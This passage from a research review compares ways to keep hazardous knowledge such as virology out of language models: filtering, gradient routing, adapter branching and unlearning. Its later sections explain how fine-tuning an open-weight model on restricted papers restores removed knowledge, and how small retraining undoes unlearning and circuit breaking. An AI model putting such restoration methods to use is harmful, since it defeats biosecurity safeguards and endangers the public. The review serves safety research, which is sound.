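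MaxEnt preserved general ability but removed little, and a small amount of fine-tuning brought back nearly all of it.

DEMix performed poorly throughout. Without a shared core, its deadline expert had to learn basic language from deadline stories alone, which make up only about 2% of the text. In one sample, it wrote that time was running out and then immediately repeated the phrase. Its low score on missing topics therefore doesn't show that removal worked.

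A shortage of text is less likely to explain the score of 0.25 on general stories, since the general expert trained on 44 of the 48 topics. DEMix also worked well when Gururangan and colleagues trained it on eight large collections. Its failure here is good evidence against giving a small restricted subject an expert with no shared core, but weaker evidence against DEMix in general.

### Four real subjects

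The second comparison used models with 800 million parameters. The general text totaled 16 billion tokens: 13.4 billion from educational web pages, 2.4 billion from computer code and 160 million from scientific papers. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code had about 40 million tokens each.

Roland and colleagues included the general scientific papers as a control. Most of the restricted text also consisted of papers, and a model that had never seen a paper would do badly on virology papers partly because their layout and citations were unfamiliar. Because the general text includes similarly formatted papers, the scores mostly reflect knowledge of the subject.

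In the relearning test, the researchers allowed up to 200 passes through the half-million tokens on the missing subject and kept the best result. The table gives averages over the five versions.

| Method | General text | Subject kept | Subject left out | Left out, after fine-tuning | Training compute | Parameters to store |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered runs | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 5× | 5× |
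| Branching, full copies | similar | similar | similar | similar | 1× | 5× |
| Branching, LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 1× | about 1.25× |
| MaxEnt (unlearning) | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 1× | 5× |

MaxEnt had the lowest score on the missing subjects before fine-tuning and by far the highest afterwards, so anyone who tested the methods only before fine-tuning would have picked the one that protects least. MaxEnt's results also varied a lot between runs, with a margin of error of 0.17 on general text.

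The other methods removed the subjects about equally well. GRAM regained slightly more of the removed knowledge under fine-tuning than filtering or LoRA branching did, which fits its design, since its core learns from half of the restricted batches.

Filtering takes five times as much training when a developer wants five versions of the model. A developer who wants only a public model and one for the virology laboratory would need two filtering runs, so GRAM or branching would halve the training. The difference in storage would also be smaller. Two separate models have twice as many parameters as one, while a single module or adapter adds about 6 percent.

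Separate filtering's score of 0.82 on the subjects it kept seems low, since those models trained on the subject in the ordinary way. The researchers suggest that GRAM does better because it trains on all four subjects, and learning one may help with another. But part of the difference may come from the training code. The filtered, GRAM and LoRA models of this size used an older version, while the baseline used a newer one. In a test at 200 million parameters, an ordinary model trained on all the text with the older code scored only 0.76 on the restricted subjects and 0.95 on general text, compared with 1 for the same model with the newer code. GRAM's extra sampling of restricted text partly offset the older code's effect. A filtered run with the newer code would probably score above 0.82, so that score isn't a good reason to prefer GRAM.

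The averages also hide large differences between subjects. With only its virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. LoRA branching showed the same pattern, at 0.10, 0.60 and 0.72. Almost no Lisp ability remained, perhaps because Lisp's syntax is so unlike anything else in the training text. Cybersecurity scores may have stayed higher because the cybersecurity collection, which consisted of academic papers on security, networking, cryptography and operating systems, overlapped with the general text, which included plenty of code and some computer science.

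If each missing subject scores about the same in every version, the averages imply virology scores of about 0.69 for GRAM with its virology module off, 0.65 for a filtered model and 0.63 for LoRA branching. These public versions therefore predict virology text as well as the baseline did about two-thirds of the way through its training. Much of what they predict well is ordinary scientific English, as with the sentence about latent herpes, but the average of 0.54 makes the removal of virology look more complete than it was.

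### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether these results depend on model size, the researchers trained models of seven sizes with filtering, LoRA branching and GRAM. They increased the training text in proportion to model size, at about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to use computing efficiently. Restricted text stayed at 1 percent of the general text. To save computing, they trained one filtered model at each size instead of five, keeping virology and leaving out the other three subjects. The table gives average scores on those three subjects.

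| Parameters | General training tokens | Left out: filtering | Left out: GRAM | After fine-tuning: filtering | After fine-tuning: GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 100 million | 2.1 billion | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
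| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

As the models grew, they fell further behind the baseline on the missing subjects. LoRA branching followed the same trend and stayed within 0.03 of filtering throughout. The researchers guess that a small baseline improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger baseline has already learned most of that, so more of its improvement comes from the subject itself.

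The widening gap is good news for a developer of large models, though the trend flattens between 2 and 5 billion parameters. The gap isn't direct evidence about virology. Roland and colleagues describe it as a gap on virology, but the scores come from versions that kept virology, and at 800 million parameters those scores match the average for the other three subjects.

The improvement after fine-tuning needs more caution, because the attacker had the same half-million tokens at every model size. At 50 million parameters, that was more than a fifth of all the text on each subject in the baseline's training, and fine-tuning on it made the filtered model better than the baseline. At 5 billion parameters, it was only about 0.2 percent of that text. Larger models may therefore resist a fixed amount of fine-tuning data but be no harder to restore for an attacker whose data grows with the model.

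Roland and colleagues trained the two largest sizes only once each, so the small differences between methods at those sizes could be chance, but the order was the same at all seven sizes. Filtering did best on general text, followed by GRAM and then LoRA branching. At 5 billion parameters the scores were 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94. If gaps of that size held for a $490 million training run, GRAM's shortfall would be worth about $10 million of training and LoRA branching's about $17 million, both small compared with the price of a second run.

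GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters is an outlier. With its module on, GRAM scored 1.51, while filtering scored 1.01 and LoRA branching 1.05. Taken at face value, this means the baseline would have needed about 50% more training to predict virology text as well as GRAM. The researchers don't believe GRAM is this much better and attribute the result to their training settings. For the smaller models, they had sampled restricted text more often to compensate for older code. At 5 billion parameters, they switched to newer code that didn't need this correction, but left the extra sampling in place. They expect that with the right setting GRAM would score about the same as the other two.

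The explanation is plausible, since GRAM had scored 1.11 at 200 million parameters with the newer code and no extra sampling. It also means the largest models differ from the smaller ones in code as well as size. Filtering and LoRA branching switched to the newer code at the same point, so some of their gain on virology between 2 and 5 billion parameters may come from the code change.

### Turning on several subjects at once

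Roland and colleagues also turned on every module or adapter at once in the 800-million-parameter models, a combination neither method had used in training.

| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all four | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 (off) | 0.95 | 0.72 (off) | 0.79 |
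| Nuclear physics | 0.65 (off) | 0.96 | 0.60 (off) | 0.83 |
| Lisp | 0.07 (off) | 0.84 | 0.10 (off) | 0.84 |

GRAM's modules worked together with only a small loss. The researchers describe its virology performance as steady, but its score on general text fell by 0.06.

The adapters interfered with one another much more than GRAM's modules did. With all four on, the model lost about a fifth of its score on general text and nearly as much on virology. Its cybersecurity score rose only from 0.72 to 0.79, so a security researcher would gain very little from turning on the cybersecurity adapter along with the others. The researchers can't fully explain the difference, but one likely reason is that GRAM's core is trained on general text with a random module on, so it learns to tolerate added modules, while the base model under the adapters is frozen before any adapter exists.

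None of this is a drawback for a laboratory that needs only virology, because a single adapter works well. If a few customers need two subjects, the developer could train another adapter on both. Training an adapter for each combination would become tedious if there were many combinations of subjects, and GRAM would then have an advantage.

The kind of weights in the module probably doesn't explain the difference between GRAM and branching. In a separate test with 100-million-parameter models, the team used LoRA adapters as GRAM's modules, and branched a filtered model with small MLP blocks instead of adapters. Swapping the kind of module made little difference to the scores, while the choice between GRAM's training and branching made more. A developer choosing between the two is therefore mainly deciding whether to train on the restricted text during pretraining or after it.

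### How far the results carry

The team scored the models only on loss and did no post-training. It did not test them on tasks such as planning an experiment or finding a software flaw, which models of this size would have failed anyway. Loss usually predicts performance on other tests, but Guo and colleagues found that a model's medical loss could improve while its answers to medical questions got worse. A model whose virology module scores 0.99 might therefore still be a poor assistant to virologists.

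The restricted text made up only about 0.25 percent of the total per subject, while the word list of O'Brien and colleagues flagged 8.42 percent of documents for biology alone. In the test on children's stories, the restricted share was about 8 percent (four of 48 topics), and branching lost a good deal of general ability under the fixed budget. Roland and colleagues accept that the methods' results might differ more with more restricted text, or with several passes through it.

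Those conditions would probably hurt the adapters most. Each adapter had about 49 million parameters, as many as a GRAM module, and trained on 40 million tokens for little more than one pass. By the earlier rough estimate of adapter capacity, that text would fill only about a fifth of an adapter, but a collection ten times as large would exceed its capacity. The results therefore support LoRA branching more strongly for a small archive of virology papers than for a subject as broad as cybersecurity, where the useful text could run to billions of tokens.

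Roland and colleagues have changed their view of adapters. In an earlier conference abstract, when their largest model had 2 billion parameters, they claimed that their method, GRAM, preserved abilities better than LoRA. In the July paper the two are about equal when only one subject is on, and they now call LoRA with a well-chosen mixture of text a strong baseline. They say that GRAM's advantages rest on two isolated experiments, one on combining subjects and the other on training with half the labels missing. The comparison is more credible because the team reported a result so favourable to GRAM's main rival. But no independent group appears to have repeated it, and the team tested only one unlearning method, MaxEnt, whose poor result doesn't rule out the others.

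When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues posted a summary on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can keep learning after release and work out missing knowledge. Someone replied that the same question applies to filtering, and argued that both methods would still help. If a user has to give a model a large amount of virology text before it can give dangerous advice, the developer can watch for that text and step in, and the user has to pay for the model to process it.

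The reply applies only to models with closed weights and to knowledge that a user supplies. A model that could work out virology from general biology would not need a user to supply any suspicious text, and tests of how well small models predict virology papers can't show how close a much larger model would come to doing this.

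## What if hazardous text is mislabelled or cannot be separated from ordinary science?

In almost all the experiments by Roland and colleagues, every document had the right label. A real developer has to use a classifier that makes mistakes, so some virology papers will end up in the public model's general training text. Even perfect labels may not be enough, because a model could learn some hazardous abilities from ordinary biology.

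### How missed text reaches the public model

When a filter misses a virology paper, the public model learns from it. A filter that works on whole documents also lets through hazardous passages in the documents it keeps, as *DETER* (2026) points out. Model branching has the same weakness because it starts from a filtered base.

Gradient routing, which steers what a model learns from labelled text into a removable module, may handle mislabelled text better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Suppose the labelled papers have taught the virology module to recognise viral proteins. If the module is active when the model trains on an unlabelled page about a vaccine, it helps predict the words on that page. This keeps the loss low, so the rest of the model has little left to learn from the page. When the developer removes the module, the model loses much of what it knew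 about vaccines, including what it learned from unlabelled pages.

Cloud and colleagues saw signs of this in a model with 303 million parameters. They routed only the word "California" to one of the many numbers that each layer passes to the next. After training, the words most closely tied to that number also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

### Tests with missing labels

In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Cloud and colleagues ran an experiment on children's stories, using forests as a stand-in for the hazardous subject. They withheld some of the labels and treated the unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones. Whenever labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, even after the researchers retrained each model on 64 forest stories. With half the labels missing, the loss on forest stories rose by about 0.5 with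 routing and 0.3 with filtering. With three-quarters missing, it rose by about 0.25 with routing and 0.15 with filtering.

DEMix, which gives each subject its own expert, failed the same test. Unless every label was present, deleting its forest expert made the model better at forest stories. This happened because the general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories. Only one DEMix expert runs at a time in each layer, so the forest expert did not run on those unlabelled stories. This fits the idea that absorption requires the module and the rest of the model to work together.

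Shilov and colleagues tested their version, selective gradient masking, on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted subject. Filtering lost effectiveness quickly when it missed even a little Spanish text, while gradient masking got worse much more slowly. With 1 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the masked model was almost as poor at Spanish as a perfectly filtered one. Its English was slightly worse than the filtered model's, at about the level that model had reached four-fifths of the way through training.

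They also measured how much of the unlabelled Spanish the public version had learned:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens in training

In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but with the reserved weights removed it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Dividing the second number by the first gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering always has a leakage of 1 by this definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. For the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models.

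The trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models was tiny. Spanish is also easy to isolate because most Spanish words never appear in an English story, whereas virology papers share most of their vocabulary with the rest of biology.

Roland and colleagues tested the most realistic subjects. They removed half the labels from the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and LoRA branching treated all the unlabelled text as general. GRAM, the team's own method, has a module for each restricted subject. For an unlabelled batch, it switched on every module and updated all the weights. The table gives compute ratios for the public versions.

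| Method, with half the labels missing | General text | Restricted subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branching | not given | 0.85 |
| GRAM, all modules off | 0.96 | 0.60 |

GRAM has a large lead on the restricted subjects but loses a little general ability. However, the researchers had to shrink each module to an eighth of its usual relative size and make the core slightly smaller to get good results. They don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the modules now trained on half of all the general text, so large ones would have taken up general knowledge that the public version then lost. The team scored only the version with every module off, so nobody knows whether such small modules would make a good specialist.

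### What the label tests leave open

Absorption describes what happens in these experiments, but its mechanism is unclear. To investigate it, Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly different texts would change each group of weights if nothing were blocked. Spanish text would change the reserved weights much more than the general ones, as expected from absorption. But it would also change the general weights almost as much as English text would, which is hard to reconcile with how little Spanish those weights learned. They suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues offer absorption as a hypothesis for GRAM's result and leave the investigation to others.

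Missing labels are also an easier problem than wrong ones. In the GRAM test, the training program could identify unlabelled text and switched on the modules for it. If a classifier had confidently marked virology papers as general, GRAM's usual rules would have trained the core on most of them without any module. The English and Spanish test also avoided this problem, because the text that trained the model without its reserved weights contained no Spanish.

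The researchers in both tests chose the unlabelled text at random, so the modules still saw labelled examples of every kind. A real classifier is more likely to miss a whole category, such as papers in another language or a branch of virology with its own vocabulary, and the module might then learn nothing relevant. Ward and colleagues used detectors with systematic blind spots, but they were trying to remove unwanted behaviour rather than knowledge. In image generation, *Pristine Models* (2026) reports that a strategy like GRAM's isolated unsafe content less well than a method with explicit control over the separation.

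### Is gradient routing better than filtering?

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a capable model will learn dangerous information from mislabelled text whenever this helps it predict the rest. With filtering, the model can store that information only in its general weights. Routing provides a separate module for it, so the model doesn't need to store the same facts twice. The post acknowledges that this assumes the module is big enough. It adds that a developer could monitor the module's activity to see when the model is using dangerous knowledge. That would help supervise the specialist, but not the public version once the developer has deleted the module.

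One reader replied that leading developers care a lot about performance, and that routing had made the model worse at ordinary stories in the forest experiment. For open-weight models, the reader thought routing with partial labels was still well behind the filtering of O'Brien and colleagues. The routing example was the virology experiment by Cloud and colleagues, which routed only 20 words and word pieces. The reader expected that nearly complete labels would probably close the gap, but that the choice would then depend on performance, where filtering would probably win. The reader accepted that partial labels are far easier to produce than a thorough filter, and saw this as the main reason to use routing.

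Another reader worried that gradients passing back through the designated weights could teach the same material to earlier layers, which the developer wouldn't delete. This reader put the chance of a significant leak at around 63 percent, then added that the post described experiments that had already been run. Selective gradient masking prevents this leak for labelled text, because that text can't change general weights in any layer.

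Shilov and colleagues tested gradient masking on Wikipedia articles. An automatic classifier had assigned each article one topic, so an article filed under medicine could contain plenty of biology. The team compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less computing an ordinary model would need to match each tested model, so a high figure means the tested model is weak on that subject.

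| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking, biology weights removed | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures mean that the filtered models performed better than the ordinary one, because they trained more on other subjects in the time saved on biology. Gradient masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring sciences than the strict filter did. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology, did far less harm to medicine and chemistry, and was better on general topics, so the expectation that filtering would perform better was correct in this case.

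The settings that made gradient masking look best at removing biology also produced a specialist that would be of little use to the laboratory. With those settings, shown in the table, the version that still had its biology weights was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could match it with 85 percent less computing. Those weights were a small part of the network and the only part that the labelled biology articles could change. When the researchers enlarged that part and let biology text train some shared weights too, the specialist improved, and an ordinary model could match it with only 30 percent less computing. But the public version then kept more biology. An ordinary model could match it with 88 percent less computing, compared with 95 percent for the weak filter.

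Filtering can also work with a weak classifier. Rathi and Radford, who filtered out medical words instead of whole documents, found that filtering became much less effective when they flipped some of their labels at random. Even their best classifier was wrong about 11 percent of words. But a poor classifier still made a good filter if they set it to remove anything slightly suspicious and trained a larger model, although they also lost more biology that way.

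The two teams disagree about what happens as models grow. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models will need more accurate filters. They cite research on data poisoning, which found that the number of harmful documents an attacker must plant in the training text to affect a model stays roughly constant as the model gets larger. Planted documents are only loosely analogous to virology papers that a filter misses, so the direct measurements by Rathi and Radford deserve more weight, though their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

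For now, the case for routing is strongest when a developer can label only part of the text. O'Brien and colleagues' word list caught 98 percent of target documents in one test, and nobody has compared GRAM with filtering when labelling misses so few documents.

### When ordinary science is enough

Abilities are entangled when they depend on much of the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, since much of what a person would need to know to build one is general biology. Removing only the text about weapons might leave a model able to work out the rest, while removing everything relevant might make it useless for biology. Cloud and colleagues suggest that gradient routing could isolate a narrower part of the knowledge, but they claim only a better trade-off, because removing one entangled ability may necessarily damage the other.

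The most direct test involves Evo 2, a genome model that anyone can download. It learns to predict DNA sequences much as a language model learns to predict words. Its developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval to find out how well this had worked. They measured how well the 7-billion-parameter version could predict the genomes of viruses found in people, the effects of mutations on those viruses, and how harmful different influenza strains are to mice.

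The researchers first used the probabilities Evo 2 gave to different sequences to predict the effects of mutations. These predictions had a correlation of only 0.034 with laboratory results, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that takes the numbers inside the model as input, to a small share of the laboratory results and tested it on the rest. Without any further training of Evo 2, the probe reached a correlation of 0.159, about as good as a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. A probe for the harmfulness of influenza strains reached 0.46.

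As a control, Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genome sequences. Evo 2 did 53 percent better than Llama on mutations and 77 percent better on influenza, so Llama scored about 0.10 and 0.26. More than half of the probe's success may therefore be unrelated to what Evo 2 learned about genomes. Evo 2's advantage over Llama suggests that it did learn something relevant to viruses, but the tests can't show whether this came from other organisms' DNA or from viral sequences the developers had missed.

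Further training restored some abilities quickly. After less than an hour of training on one chip, using other species in the same genus, Evo 2 could predict sequences from an excluded viral species about as well as harmless DNA. Transfer between genera was much weaker. In one virus family the model improved by about 20 percent but still did worse than on harmless DNA, and in another it hardly improved. Excluding a whole branch of related viruses therefore protects better than excluding a few species. The correlation on mutations rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after about 29 chip-hours.

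These experiments don't show that Evo 2 could help anyone cause harm. In *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Siegel and Henderson call its predictions too modest and unreliable to be easily misused. The data on harmfulness covered only influenza A in mice. They tested no other filtered model, and they didn't test whether Evo 2 could design working viral proteins or predict which species a virus can infect.

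Training Evo 2 on influenza genomes made it much better at predicting them but improved the probe's estimate of harmfulness by only about 5 percent. This is a concern for researchers who judge language models by loss alone.

### What entanglement does to each kind of specialist

A specialist model trained in a separate, unfiltered run learns from both the restricted papers and the ordinary science around them, so it isn't weakened when the two are hard to separate. Filtering does weaken the public model in that case, as the strict filter on Wikipedia showed. A developer who keeps widening the filter can end up with a public model that is bad at science and still retains some knowledge of the hazardous subject.

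Branching is more sensitive to how much the filter removes. If the filter removed only advanced virology, the branch can build on the biology its base model was trained on. If it removed most of biology, the later training has to cover the missing biology as well as the virology, which may be too much for a LoRA adapter.

With GRAM, the core learns whatever it can from the general text, and removing a module takes away only what the module added. Labelling more of the neighbouring science as restricted would move more of it into the module, but the public would then lose that science too. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate subjects that overlap heavily. A separately trained expert, as in FlexOlmo, has the same limit.

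Unlearning after training has to change weights that the model uses for both hazardous knowledge and ordinary science. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) gives this as the reason unlearning tends to suppress hazardous knowledge without removing it.

Classifiers that screen requests and answers have an advantage over data filtering because they don't depend on where the model's knowledge came from. If a filtered model works out a dangerous answer from ordinary biology, a classifier can still block it. A developer with closed weights therefore has a reason to keep the classifiers even after careful filtering.

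### Working out what was missing

A model that reasons well could combine ordinary facts to reach a conclusion that its developer had filtered out. Yang and colleagues describe knowledge as links between ideas, some stated outright and others that follow from them. Filtering removes the links stated in restricted papers, but a model could still infer those that also follow from general biology. Better reasoning, more time to reason and access to scientific tools would each let it infer more of them.

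Roland and colleagues' scaling results seem to suggest the opposite, since filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as both grew. However, each model only had to predict the next word of a paper, without reasoning first, and a larger filtered model can still know more than a smaller one.

A model can probably work out some kinds of filtered knowledge by reasoning more easily than others. A person who understands a programming language well can find a flaw in a program without having read about that flaw, so filtering out security papers may do little to stop a strong coding model from learning to do the same. But the result of a particular virology experiment often can't be deduced from general principles, so someone has to do the experiment or read about it. Before assuming that removing papers has limited the public model, a developer could test it on hard problems in the restricted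 subject, with time to reason and the tools that users will have.

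## How hard is it to restore the knowledge under each option?

An outsider doesn't have to wait for the public model to work out the missing virology by reasoning. Anyone who has its weights can train it on virology papers, which is also how a developer makes a specialist by branching. This leads to an awkward argument for a developer who relies on filtering:

1. A developer can make a good specialist by training the filtered model a little further on the missing subject.
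2. An outsider who has the public model's weights starts from the same model.
3. The outsider can get the same text, or text that is just as good.
4. The outsider has the computing and the skill to train on it.

If all four claims hold, an outsider can build the specialist too, and the only protection filtering gives an open-weight model is the resources needed to branch it. Training the specialist in a separate, unfiltered run wouldn't change this, because an outsider could still branch the public filtered model. Any evidence that branching works well for the developer is therefore also evidence that filtering is a weaker safeguard for open weights.

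An outsider can't retrain a closed-weight model independently unless someone steals the weights. A developer that lets customers fine-tune a closed model gives them some of this ability, but can screen the text they train on.

### What the developer has that an outsider lacks

Computing adds little to the difficulty of restoring the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used about 34 chip-hours for each relearning run, or 0.2 percent of the 15,632 they used to train the model. If computing grows in proportion to parameters, the same run on a trillion-parameter model would take about 5,000 chip-hours and cost about $10,000 at $2 an hour. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands.

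O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be the harder thing to get. WMDP, the benchmark and paper collection used in these experiments, cost over $200,000, and they think a truly hazardous collection would take even more expertise to assemble. The $200,000 is probably a poor guide to the cost of the papers alone, because it also paid for expert-written questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database. An outsider would have much more trouble getting unpublished laboratory results, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict access to new data of that kind.

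How much text the outsider needs also depends on what the filter left behind. The genome model Evo 2 quickly learned to predict an excluded virus from its close relatives, but hardly improved when the relatives were distant.

The developer also has a better starting point. It can branch before mid-training and rehearse with the original general text. An outsider usually gets only the finished model and has to guess what text it was trained on. This guesswork may explain Guo and colleagues' poor results with Llama 3 8B. But an outsider can tolerate more damage to the model's other abilities than the developer can. Someone who wants only virology won't mind if the model gets worse at contract law, as long as it can still reason.

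The developer's clearest advantage in skill over an outsider is in post-training. The developer can hire virologists to write problems and grade the specialist model's answers, so that the model learns to use facts as well as recite them. An outsider who downloads a finished assistant gets most of the general post-training with it but has no such experts. A novice would gain the most from the restored knowledge but is also least able to tell whether the retrained model's answers are right.

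### Two results that seem to conflict

The experimental results appear to conflict on how well a filtered model learns a missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered model on 305 million tokens of the missing biology, and it still performed noticeably worse than the unfiltered baseline. Roland and colleagues trained branches of filtered models on only about 40 million tokens per subject, and these nearly matched a baseline trained on everything.

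| | O'Brien and colleagues | Roland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | 800 million parameters |
| Restricted text in the baseline's training | Roughly 5.7 billion tokens (estimate) | 40 million tokens per subject |
| Restricted text in the later training | About 150 million tokens, used twice | About 40 million tokens |
| Later learning rate, compared with the pretraining peak | One-fifteenth | One-fifth for full copies, the same for adapters |
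| General text mixed in | None | One to four batches per restricted batch |
| Measure | Questions about biology | Loss on papers |

The baselines were trained on very different amounts of restricted text. In the experiment by Roland and colleagues, the branch and the baseline trained on about the same amount of virology text, so the experiment tested only whether the timing of that training mattered. O'Brien and colleagues compared their retrained model with a baseline trained on 550 billion tokens of unfiltered text, including whatever that text contained about the target subjects.

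They don't say how much that was, but one of their filters allows a rough estimate. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier removed 0.94 percent of pretraining documents and 2.02 percent of annealing documents. If these were of average length, they contained about 5.7 billion tokens. The papers used for relearning would then amount to less than 3 percent of what the baseline had seen. The classifier made mistakes in both directions, so the true share could be quite different, but it is very unlikely to be near 100 percent.

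The low learning rate may also have held the filtered model back. Guo and colleagues found that a smaller model learned little medicine at a rate slightly higher than the one O'Brien and colleagues used. The best rate varies between models, and O'Brien's team tried to make relearning as effective as possible. But they acknowledge that other methods would probably recover more knowledge, so their result is a lower limit on what an outsider could achieve.

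Rehearsal probably explains less. O'Brien and colleagues found that mixing Wikipedia text into the biology papers didn't help the model recover the missing knowledge. Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute for the model's original training text, but rehearsal mainly protects what a model already knows.

The difference in measures alone could explain much of the apparent conflict. Guo and colleagues saw a model get better at predicting medical text while its answers to medical questions got worse. Nobody tested the branched models of Roland and colleagues on an exam, and those models might also have fallen short on one.

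The two results are therefore compatible. A filtered model can apparently learn to predict a subject's text almost as well late in training as it would have from the start, if it gets the same text. A small fraction of that text isn't enough, at least for answering questions. Training the larger filtered model on everything its filter had removed would best settle the matter, but neither team tried it.

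If this reading is right, an outsider's main obstacle is collecting enough text. The developer has already collected it by filtering out the hazardous documents. Those documents are the best material for training a specialist, and they would be just as useful to an outsider who stole them. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the filtered-out documents as a precaution.

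### Why unlearned knowledge comes back so fast

Post-hoc unlearning fails much more quickly than filtering, and an experiment from 2024 helps explain why. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, wanted to distinguish knowledge that is gone from knowledge that is only hard to reach. Suppose a model knows whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the model's original weights and U(θ) its weights after unlearning. The fact is gone if

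I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In words, someone who examined the new weights would learn nothing about which year is correct.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers used an indirect test. They collected facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model answered those correctly, they must still have been in its weights, because the retraining hadn't supplied them.

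Deeb and Roger tried this on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU, the one that Rathi and Radford later compared with filtering. They measured the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent with every method, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5 percent. Even when the researchers pushed RMU so far that the model did very badly on everything else, retraining on only 628 questions still brought back much of the missing knowledge.

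Unlearning probably suppresses a model's use of its knowledge across a whole subject. Retraining on some of the facts removes the suppression, so the others return too. A filtered model never learned the missing facts, so it has to learn each one from text that contains it or infer it from other knowledge. In a control that shows the difference, the researchers invented names and birth years, took a model that had never learned them, and retrained it on some of the list. It got at most 31.2 percent of the rest right, not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

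When the researchers taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, two of the three methods worked well, with a recovery rate below 35 percent, which is fairly close to guessing. So a developer who tests an unlearning method on facts just added by fine-tuning may greatly overestimate how well the method works on knowledge from pretraining.

The test can show that a model still has some knowledge, but it can't prove that the knowledge is gone. A removal method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that retraining on some facts wouldn't reveal the others. The test also works only for separate facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces.

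Later experiments found much the same weakness in other methods. A little retraining restored most of what MaxEnt had removed, and training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo circuit breaking. *K-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, covers thirteen unlearning methods, including some that leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running. These preserve general ability, but *K-Bench* warns that they may suppress an answer without removing the knowledge behind it. Such a method would give an open-weight model very little protection, because whoever downloads the model also controls how it runs.

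### What half a million tokens can show

In their relearning test, Roland and colleagues gave each model 512 passages on the missing subject, about 1.3 percent of the text the baseline had seen on it. That is far too little to teach a model virology. If knowledge returns after so little training, most of it was probably already in the model, so the test is a good way to detect suppression, which it found with MaxEnt.

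The test is much less informative about a determined outsider with a library of papers, for whom the team's branching results are a better guide. A LoRA branch is a filtered model trained on about 80 times as much restricted text as the relearning test allowed. With the adapter off, the model scored 0.51 on the missing subjects, and training on half a million tokens raised this only to 0.56. With an adapter trained on the full 40 million tokens, it scored 0.98.

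The researchers present the 0.56 as evidence of robust removal and the 0.98 as evidence of a good specialist. If the model's weights are open, an outsider could reach either figure, depending on how much data they have. The 0.98 measures only loss, so it doesn't show that the outsider would have a useful virology assistant.

Nobody has run the larger, 40-million-token test on a GRAM model with its modules deleted. In the small test, such a model regained slightly more knowledge than a filtered one did, so there is no reason to expect it to regain less in the larger test.

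### What OpenAI found with its own open model

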